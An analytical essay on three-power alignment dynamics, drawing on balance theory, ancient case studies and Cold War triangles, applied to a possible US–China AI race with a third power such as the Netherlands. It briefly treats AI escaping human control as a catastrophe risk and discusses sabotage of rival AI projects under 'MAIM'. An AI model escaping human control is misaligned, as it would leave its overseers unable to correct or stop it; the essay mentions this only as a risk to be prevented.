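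In two of Motin's historical cases, the third power failed to rescue the one under attack. When Wei invaded Shu in 263, Wu launched attacks to distract it, as Wagner's logic would suggest, but they failed. Wu then hurried to seize eastern Shu before Wei could. In late 203 BC, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, two of the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great's, secretly agreed to divide the third, Egypt. By the middle of 200 BC, the Seleucids were threatening the Egyptian heartland, and Macedon was taking cities in the Aegean instead of changing sides. Egypt asked Rome for help, and Rome, which was outside the system, intervened against both attackers.

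So a third power often has a reason to rescue the victim, but it can be too weak to do so or may prefer its share of the spoils. Waltz's prediction fit these two cases better than Wagner's, though both victims had already survived as great powers for decades.

### Sharing a prize by majority

Even if all three powers are sure to survive, they may never settle who is allied with whom. Suppose A, B and C have 90 units to divide, and any two can impose a split on the third. They might begin with 30 each, but A and B can do better by taking 45 each and leaving C with nothing. C then offers B 50 and keeps 40. That leaves A with nothing, so A offers C 45 and keeps 45.

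The split can keep changing forever, because at least one power always has something that the other two can take and share, leaving both better off. Game theorists say that such a game has an empty "core", meaning that whatever the division, some coalition would change it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proposed a looser solution. They considered the three divisions in which one pair shares everything equally. No pair can make both its members better off by moving from one of these divisions to another, because one member would get 45 either way. For any division outside this "stable set", both members of some pair would do better under one of the three. We should therefore expect two powers to share the prize, but the theory does not determine which two.

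In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) studied contests in which a stronger coalition can take wealth from a weaker one and some players add more to a coalition's power than others. With three players, the core can contain up to six divisions of wealth, and the stable set is either unique or doesn't exist. Thus only some contests among three unequal powers have a lasting outcome.

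Scholars often attribute war between two states to poor information. *Bargaining and war in multi actor disputes* (Gallop, 2016) describes how a state unsure of its opponent's strength or resolve may gamble on a small offer and end up at war if the opponent is tougher than expected. Three powers would still face the majority problem even if they were perfectly informed.

The argument that three-power systems are unstable depends on the powers competing for a fixed prize. Territory is nearly fixed, but security and trade are not, since all three powers can become safer or richer at the same time.

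### Balanced and unbalanced triangles

Structural balance theory predicts more definitely which alignments should last. It grew out of the psychologist Fritz Heider's work in the 1940s on how people feel about one another, and Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary gave it a mathematical form in 1956. The theory counts friendly ties as positive and hostile ties as negative. A triangle is balanced and should persist if the product of its three signs is positive. If the product is negative, at least one tie is under pressure to change.

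A ménage à trois is balanced because all three signs are positive. A stable marriage is also balanced, because its two negative signs cancel out. A romantic triangle is unbalanced because the pivot's two friends are enemies and each wants the pivot to choose. A unit veto is unbalanced because any two of the enemies could unite against the third. As an example of this pressure, Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* cites Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but were closer than they would otherwise have been because both were hostile to Israel.

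Dittmer agrees that some patterns are more stable than others, but he calls the ménage "relatively unstable and transient". He differs from balance theory because the theory assumes that states want consistent friendships, which a ménage provides, while in his game they want a better role, and a ménage member would rather be a spouse.

Shao's role-playing game, in which groups of players competed for European territory, is a rough test. The table's chance column shows how often each pattern would occur in 81 observations if every tie were equally likely to be friendly or hostile.

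| Pattern | Product of signs | Expected by chance | Shao's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ménage à trois | Positive | 10 | 1 |
| Stable marriage | Positive | 30 | 57 |
| Romantic triangle | Negative | 30 | 9 |
| Unit veto | Negative | 10 | 14 |

Balance theory explains marriages and romantic triangles well, and Dittmer explains the ménage well. However, land was the only prize in the game, which made ménages hard to sustain. The unit vetoes don't fit the original balance theory well, but the sociologist James Davis proposed a weaker version in 1967 that also allows three mutual enemies.

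After 1972 the United States drifted from being the pivot, on good terms with both China and the Soviet Union, towards a marriage with China. This also favours balance theory, since a government that only wanted the best role would have kept good relations with both.

### A cycle of alignments

The earlier scoring formula shows what would happen if the powers cared only about their roles. This continues the reference's own illustration, with the weight *w* again set to 1.5.

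| Change | Who agrees to it | Gain for each of them | Change for the third power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ménage à trois to stable marriage | Two members, who exclude the third | 1 | −4 |
| Stable marriage to romantic triangle | The outcast and one spouse, who make up | 2 | −3 |
| Romantic triangle to ménage à trois | The two wings, who reconcile | 2 | −3 |

The third change brings the powers back to where they started, and two of them can then exclude the third again. A unit veto leads into the same cycle, because any two powers in it gain 2 each by making peace, which creates a marriage. No pattern is stable, since in each one some pair of powers can do better by changing it.

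Changing a tie usually does a power some harm, such as lost contracts or a leader's embarrassment. For every change in the table, two powers agree and each alters one tie. If the harm to each is less than 1 point, the cycle continues. If it is between 1 and 2 points, the outcast and the wings still gain by making friends, but excluding someone from a ménage no longer brings a net gain, so the powers reach a ménage and stay there. Above 2 points, no power gains by changing a tie, so any existing pattern will last, even a unit veto.

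The weight *w* also affects stability. Reconciling is always worth 2 points to each side, but excluding the third power is worth 2*w* − 2. When *w* is below 1, no pair gains by excluding the third, so a ménage lasts even if changing a tie carries no penalty.

Exclusion is also hard to arrange. Suppose A and B agree to break with C. If both do, each scores 1.5. If only B does, A becomes the pivot with 3.5 and B is left as a wing with −1.5. If neither does, both stay at 0.5. Each does better by keeping its ties with C, whatever the other does, so both may hold back even though they would gain by breaking with C together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it should make a ménage more durable than the cycle suggests, unless A and B can bind each other with an enforceable treaty. Such a treaty would also let Wagner's attackers divide their victim.

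Far-sighted powers may also hold back from excluding a third because repeated exclusion can lower everyone's average score. Suppose the cycle spends equal time in each of the three patterns, and either spouse is equally likely to become the next pivot. Over one round, a power that helps exclude the third averages 1 point, twice what it would get from staying in the ménage, while the excluded power averages −1.5. Looking only one round ahead would therefore not deter anyone. But if the cycle keeps repeating and each power is equally likely to be left out every time, all three average about 0.17, a third of what a lasting ménage would give them. Even so, a government expecting to be in power for four years might reasonably prefer the first-round gain.

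### Treaties, ideology and crises

In 1981, Dittmer explained changes of pattern by the interaction of commitments and crises. Players try to freeze a pattern they like by committing themselves to a treaty or a common ideology, and periodic crises then test those commitments. In the scoring example, a commitment raises the penalty for changing a tie. A crisis reveals whether the penalty is as high as the partners thought, and may also make a new friend more valuable.

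China and the Soviet Union shared an alliance treaty and an ideology in the 1950s, but Mao used crises to test the alliance and embarrass his partner. According to Dittmer, Mao provoked a confrontation with the United States over the Taiwan Strait partly to expose Moscow's reluctance to support its ally. In 1962 he timed an attack on India to coincide with the Cuban missile crisis, and he later mocked Khrushchev as both reckless and cowardly.

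Their shared ideology may have harmed the alliance between China and the Soviet Union more than it helped. Dittmer writes that because the ideology was the basis of policy at home and abroad, each government's choices had to be correct for both countries. If one took its own path, the other took it as criticism. This left them less room to disagree about farming or the memory of Stalin than two allies would have if they wanted only each other's protection.

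Together with the changes of alignment from 1969 to 1989, this history suggests that the powers could change their ties, but only with difficulty. They took years to move from one pattern to the next, except in 1989. That May, Gorbachev visited Beijing while both countries were on fairly good terms with Washington, which was the nearest the three powers came to a ménage. Less than three weeks later, Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and the United States imposed sanctions. The ménage was brief, but it ended because of a domestic crisis, not because two powers had plotted to exclude the third.

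### Counting wars

Researchers have also used quantitative methods to test whether the number of major powers is related to the stability of the system. Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich did so in 1978, and many others have tested similar ideas. Sweijs (2010), in *The Role of Small Powers*, reviewed this work and found that scholars using different methods reach different conclusions. He thinks a clear link between the number of poles and great power war is difficult to establish, if it exists at all.

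Three-power systems are especially hard to study because, by Motin's definition, the modern era had no clear case before the current one. He therefore studied antiquity and early medieval China and counted "central wars", meaning intense wars that involve most of a system's great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one.

| System | Central wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | 4 | 20 years |
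| China's Three Kingdoms, 214–264 | 3 | 17 years |
| China's late Northern and Southern Dynasties, 535–577 | 2 | 22 years |
| All three | 9 | 19 years |

Motin puts the interval at 35 years for two-power systems and 39 years for systems of four or more. In a larger set of cases, the figures are 31 and 85 years. Three-power systems do worst in both sets.

The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two and the weakest none. Motin argues that this is because the second power has the most to gain from destroying the first and can expect the third not to help its intended victim. The weakest power, like C in the earlier example, has no interest in either of the others disappearing.

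Nine wars is a small sample for a general rule. At the rate for two-power systems, we would expect about five in 174 years. If wars occurred independently at that rate, chance alone would produce nine or more about one time in fifteen. The count also depends on judgement. Motin treats the fighting in China from 219 to 234 as one war, and leaves out a war between Egypt and Macedon in the 260s BC because it didn't seriously endanger either of them.

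A bigger problem is that in all three cases, the rivals were fighting over the remains of a larger empire. Motin chose the cases because they differ in geography, military technique and culture, so that only the number of powers would be the same. But Alexander's successors all dreamed of restoring his empire, and the Chinese rulers wanted to reunify China. States that each claim the whole of a divided country will probably fight often, however many of them there are. Powers that accept one another's right to exist could well be more peaceful.

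Alignments may matter more than the number of powers. Wayman examined the two separately, using data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965. He found that wars tended to be smaller when two powers were much stronger than the rest. War was more likely when alliances divided the states into two hostile camps, but only in the twentieth century, not the nineteenth. He argues that two camps leave nobody in the middle to host talks, propose terms or calm the dispute. A great power that depends on its ally can also be drawn into the ally's quarrels, as Germany was when it gave Austria-Hungary a "blank check" in 1914.

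A stable marriage has two camps and a spouse that may badly need its partner, while a romantic triangle has a power in the middle, on good terms with both of the others. If Wayman's twentieth-century result applies to three powers, the stable marriage, which is the pattern most likely to last according to balance theory, may also be more likely to lead to war than the romantic triangle it replaces. Making an alignment more rigid so that it is predictable would then be a risky way to keep the peace.

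The data are another source of disagreement. Mansfield warns in *The Distribution of Wars over Time* that the main lists of wars correlate poorly with one another, so researchers must choose carefully among them. Powell (1996) reports that some studies found no significant relation between the distribution of power and war, while one by Mansfield found war least likely when power was either evenly spread or very concentrated. Powell himself looks at the gap between what states have under the status quo and what their power could get them. On this view, three powers could live in peace if each was roughly satisfied with its share, and the danger of war would rise if one grew quickly.

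Great power wars have become rarer but much more destructive, which also complicates comparisons between ancient and modern systems. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, counts an average of one per decade over the past five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945.

The triangle of the United States, the Soviet Union and China belongs to this peaceful period. Motin leaves it out of his cases because China did not yet have nuclear forces that could reliably survive a first strike. After the border fighting of 1969, the three powers changed alignments several times but never went to war with one another, which is almost the reverse of the Three Kingdoms' record. Nuclear weapons probably explain much of that peace, and no ancient case can show how three powers behave when each can destroy the others.

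## Whether shifting alignments would destabilise an AI triangle

Nuclear weapons protected all three powers in the Cold War triangle, whichever side each was on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental tasks, could remove this protection. If only one state had it, that state might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Delaney gives some reasons to doubt this in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, including that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks and that dozens of warheads might survive even a very good attack. But leaders who expect to lose their nuclear protection may react much more strongly to a change of sides in an AI rivalry than Moscow did to Nixon's trip to Beijing.

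### A winner-takes-all race

*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying of the AI race, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." A leader who believes this has more to fear when the other two powers cooperate, so the weight *w* in the scoring formula is higher.

Suppose that each power loses 2.5 points by changing a tie. At *w* = 1.5, every pattern lasts. At *w* = 2.5, two members of a ménage à trois would each gain 3 points by excluding the third, so they would do it. The resulting marriage would then last, because reconciling with the outcast is still worth only 2 points. A bigger prize would therefore make a three-way friendship very hard to keep and leave one power shut out, but it wouldn't make the powers change sides endlessly.

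Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two competing states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth less as the winner's advantage over the loser grows. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is stable under more conditions when that advantage is smaller.

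A simplified calculation with their numbers shows why. Suppose two equal states have paused, each with an even chance of eventually winning safely. If one broke the pause, it would have a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and would otherwise be sure to win. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, pausing is worth 0.5, while racing is worth 0.85 minus 15 per cent of the harm from catastrophe. A state therefore keeps the pause only if it thinks catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is worth half as much as winning, the threshold falls to 0.7.

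The danger of losing control of AI could also bring the powers together. If losing control would ruin all three, a quarrel that makes the United States and China rush AI development is bad for the third power too, and *w* falls. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. Better information can solve this kind of dilemma.

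It's also unclear how many governments believe the AI race has a single prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Washington draws Beijing in, it risks losing the race, provoking a war that might turn nuclear, or letting AI escape human control. If Beijing remains unconvinced, an AI triangle should be calmer than the American rhetoric suggests.

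### Progress faster than diplomacy

The superpowers took thirty months to negotiate SALT I. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, it will grow about twentyfold in that time. A limit that looked strict when talks began could be pointless by the time the parties signed it.

A new training method or a new source of chips could change which country is ahead within months. Fast growth alone doesn't necessarily do so, since every country's computing power can grow at the same rate. A country that chose its partner because that partner was ahead might soon regret the choice, and the partner would know this. Governments would then have good reason to avoid long commitments.

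*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow, until the leader can dominate everyone else. Segal likewise thinks that middle powers might never catch up if AI improves itself quickly. A third power's choice of whom to align with would then soon stop mattering.

The most unstable period would come just before that. Laggards that expect a total loss have a reason to attack while they still can, and middle powers have a reason to choose a patron. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this choice the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a terrible war and then respect its ally's independence. If each had a 70 per cent chance, all four would happen about a quarter of the time.

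These forecasts concern a kind of AI progress that nobody has yet seen in full, so the safer conclusion is that commitments between AI partners need to be easier to revise than arms treaties were.

### What a country cannot take back

Washington could have withdrawn much of what it gave in 1972. It could have stopped selling grain to Moscow or sent the navy back to patrol the Taiwan Strait. Kissinger couldn't take back the intelligence he gave the Chinese about Soviet forces, but it went out of date as those forces moved.

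Access to an AI model on an American company's computers is even easier to reverse, as foreign users discovered in June 2026. But once another government has a copy of the weights, it can keep using the model even if relations with the supplier break down, and can pass it to the supplier's rival. The same is true of what engineers learn about training a model or running an advanced chip factory.

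If two countries trade something every month, each can respond to bad behaviour by stopping. A country that hands over its best model all at once has nothing left to withhold, which makes it harder to cooperate by exchanging favours. A careful supplier would offer access to the model instead of its weights, but this would leave the recipient dependent and keep it looking for another supplier.

Soviet help with China's nuclear programme in the 1950s is a closer comparison for an AI triangle than the trades of 1972. China kept what it had learned after the Soviet experts left, and tested its first bomb in 1964, when the two countries were already enemies.

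A copied model soon goes out of date, so it probably loses value much faster than knowledge of how to make a bomb. Know-how and chipmaking machines stay useful longer than a model, so they seem more dangerous to give to a partner that may change sides.

### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it build superintelligence alone, and that fear of sabotage would discourage everyone from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

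Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this a 70 per cent chance.
- If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. He gives this 60 per cent.
- The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives this 60 per cent too.

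Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The possible attacks range from hacking a training run to missile strikes on data centres, and Delaney thinks the milder ones are much more likely.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the most advanced AI development, identifies two main weaknesses in MAIM: there is no clear point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and sabotage would probably only delay it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, that a threat can deter even if its trigger is vague, and that delay is still worthwhile.

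The growth of computing power supports MIRI's point about delay. If a country lost 90 per cent of its AI chips but new ones kept arriving on schedule, it would regain its earlier computing power in six or seven months at recent growth rates. An attacker wanting a longer delay would have to stop the supply of new chips. Chip factories in Taiwan or South Korea could therefore become targets in a quarrel between other powers. The Taiwanese, South Korean or Dutch governments could also cause much of the same delay peacefully by refusing to sell.

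A third power also adds another possible attacker. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Delaney's figures give a 42 per cent chance that China both fears American superintelligence and acts effectively against it. If Russia were equally likely to do this and decided independently, the chance that at least one of them would do it would rise to 66 per cent. The true increase is probably smaller, since both governments would be reacting to the same events.

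More suspects make it harder to know whom to blame for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who attacked, because the project is wrecked whoever did it. That is right about the project, but a government that blamed Beijing for a Russian attack might retaliate against China. China and Russia might also each wait for the other to take the risk of attacking.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a sabotage regime is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. Two powers need two such capabilities between them, while three need six, because each must be able to monitor and stop both of the others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

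An expected change of alignment could provoke an attack before anyone has changed sides. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a signalling game in which a state that may soon have a decisive advantage tries to convince its rival that it won't abuse that advantage, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If an important supplier were about to join the leading state, the rival would have less time to decide whether to believe that assurance.

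Sanctions are a more likely response than sabotage, at least at first. Governments are known to have used export controls over AI, but there is no evidence yet of one bombing a rival's data centre to stop superintelligence.

### Do more racers mean less caution?

In the classic model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

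Two other numbers matter. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other, *µ*, is the most that teams can differ in ability. If teams know nobody's ability, including their own, each cuts safety until a better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra danger. This gives:

chance of disaster = 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*), or zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*

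With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with three. The table adds results from their other formulas, also with *µ* = 1.

| What each team knows | *e* = 0.5, two teams | *e* = 0.5, three teams | *e* = 1, two teams | *e* = 1, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Its own ability | 56% | 63% | 67% | 75% |
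| Everyone's ability | 42% | 53% | 67% | 75% |

A third team raises the chance of disaster in every row. An extra team can lower it, though, when ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 3.1 per cent with three.

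The most useful case for thinking about alignments is the one where every team's ability is known, because the strongest team's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.6, safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If a supplier helps the second team and halves the lead, the chance rises to 70 per cent. If the supplier helps the leader instead, the chance falls. In this model, which team a third power helps can matter as much as whether it races itself.

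Adding a third equal state to the simplified pause calculation also increases the temptation to race, because each state has only a one-in-three chance of winning if all pause. If losers get nothing, a state will keep to the pause only if catastrophe is at least 3.4 times as bad as winning is good, up from 2.3 times with two states. Roussel and colleagues left out a third state because computing power and talent are so concentrated in two states.

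Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

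The firms race when the risk of disaster from racing is low. When it is high, the only stable outcome of the two strategies compared is "pacing", in which firms that are level stay in step with safety research. At risks in between, either strategy can last, and the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other. Suppose profits would grow by 30 per cent a year if both raced and 10 per cent if both paced. If the firms start level with safety research, both do better by pacing when the effective risk is above 20 per cent a year. That is a high risk, and governments that care about more than profits should accept restraint at a lower one.

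Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information increases the danger. The difference seems to be that openness makes cheating less worthwhile when players can react, whereas knowing that the race is close only makes them reckless when they can't.

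Experiments provide some evidence about people, though not about governments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had players choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. If the result carries over to governments, a third racer would increase the share tempted to take risks, because two of the three could be behind at once, compared with one of two.

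*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) includes a game for any number of players. In each round, a company can move forward 1 step safely, at a cost, or 1.5 steps unsafely. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the winner may lose everything if it took too many risks. AI models playing the game followed more extreme policies than people did. The game leaves out the danger to everyone else that makes a race to superintelligence unusual.

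Market structure may also matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed. This agrees with most of Armstrong's results. But neither Armstrong's model nor the two-player models include a power that can choose which rival to help, so they support claims about changing alignments only indirectly.

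### Inspectors, hosts and a fallback

A third power could make restraint easier by helping each side check on the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead, gives outsiders a limited role in verification. The two countries would each verify compliance independently and would be the first members of an executive council, which could later add states with leverage over AI development. The draft also favours a small number of parties so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

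Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers could still be very useful inspectors, because they know how many machines and chips they have delivered and could help count them without entering anyone's data centre. Beijing might not see the Netherlands or Taiwan as neutral, but the suppliers' records would be another check on what American and Chinese spies reported. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also lists sanctions against states that try to build superintelligence and a process for orderly withdrawal, which might make a cautious government more willing to join.

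Third powers already host talks on military AI. Greminger credits the Netherlands and South Korea with leading consultations that endorsed human control, although he calls wider international efforts disjointed and reactive. He supports a proposed global compact on extreme AI risk, with shared definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers now have to build the safety frameworks because the superpowers have put their own priorities first. Yet Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold their own AI dialogue, so a third-power host would be most useful if that dialogue broke down.

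Middle powers would be less likely to change sides suddenly if they had a fallback. Brookings recommends that they stockpile advanced chips, use software they can move between suppliers, and keep open-weight models in case they lose access to proprietary ones. A government that could manage for a year without American models wouldn't need to turn to China immediately after a cut-off. But many of the best open models are Chinese, so Washington might mistake keeping them as a precaution for a change of side.

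### Restraining both leaders

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to form a coalition to stop a race to superintelligence, even if neither superpower cooperates at first. The coalition would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside it. Penalties for dangerous research would rise from export controls to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. If enough countries joined, each superpower might gain by joining too, because that would isolate its rival.

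They recommend that the agreement take effect once its members have at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The EU, Japan and South Korea roughly meet the economic condition but have only about 8 per cent of the world's people. Adding India would raise their share of the population to around 25 per cent. The coalition would therefore probably need India or many other developing countries, and would have to persuade them to accept trade losses over a danger their voters may find remote.

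Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take, including a threat to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure, but he sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. This is a strong objection, especially as Washington can reward countries one at a time for leaving the coalition. A coalition that offered inspection in return for access to AI seems more achievable than one that threatened to isolate the United States.

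### If the Netherlands changed sides

Suppose Washington cuts off foreign access to its best models for a year, with no exception for the Netherlands. The Dutch government responds by letting ASML sell EUV machines to China. The table gives the scores at *w* = 1.5, assuming that Dutch relations with China are hostile at the start. This is a simplification because ASML already sells China older machines.

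| Stage | Pattern | United States | China | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Stable marriage, China outcast | 1.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| The Dutch deal with both | Romantic triangle, Netherlands pivot | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Washington breaks with the Dutch | Stable marriage, United States outcast | −3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the Netherlands switches sides completely, it still has 1.5 points. A Dutch government following the model would therefore try to stay friends with both the United States and China, and would side with China only if the United States pushed it to. By the same scoring, the United States loses another 2 points by breaking with the Dutch, so it would do better to offer them reliable access to its AI models.

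Washington would probably still apply pressure, since it has already pressed the Dutch over lithography and showed in June 2026 how quickly it can restrict AI. It could refuse ASML permission to export machines containing American technology and withhold Nvidia chips from Dutch data centres. The Dutch would most likely give way before ASML exported any machines.

If some machines got through, China would want as many as possible, along with spare parts and training, before the Dutch changed their minds. This is a guess based on China's experience with the Soviet Union. The machines would take years to narrow the gap in computing power because China would need new factories.

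The expected gap would shrink immediately, though. In Armstrong's model, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions, and Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most likely when the two sides are nearly equal. American companies might test less, and their government might encourage them. The evidence for this comes only from models, and a frightened government could seek a deal instead.

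Japan and South Korea would have more bargaining power with Washington, which would need to avoid losing them as well. They would probably use it to ask for better access to American models while staying allies, since the Dutch decision wouldn't change their need for American protection. Their past behaviour supports this, although neither has faced such a choice before.

The years before the new Chinese factories opened would be the most dangerous. The United States might try to disable them with cyberattacks, and China might retaliate against American data centres. The nearest parallel is the Soviet Union's 1969 threats against China's nuclear installations, which led to talks rather than an attack.

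Washington might eventually win the Dutch back by guaranteeing them access to its best models. ASML would then stop shipping machines to China and servicing the ones already there. Some of those would gradually break down, but Chinese engineers would keep whatever they had learned from them.
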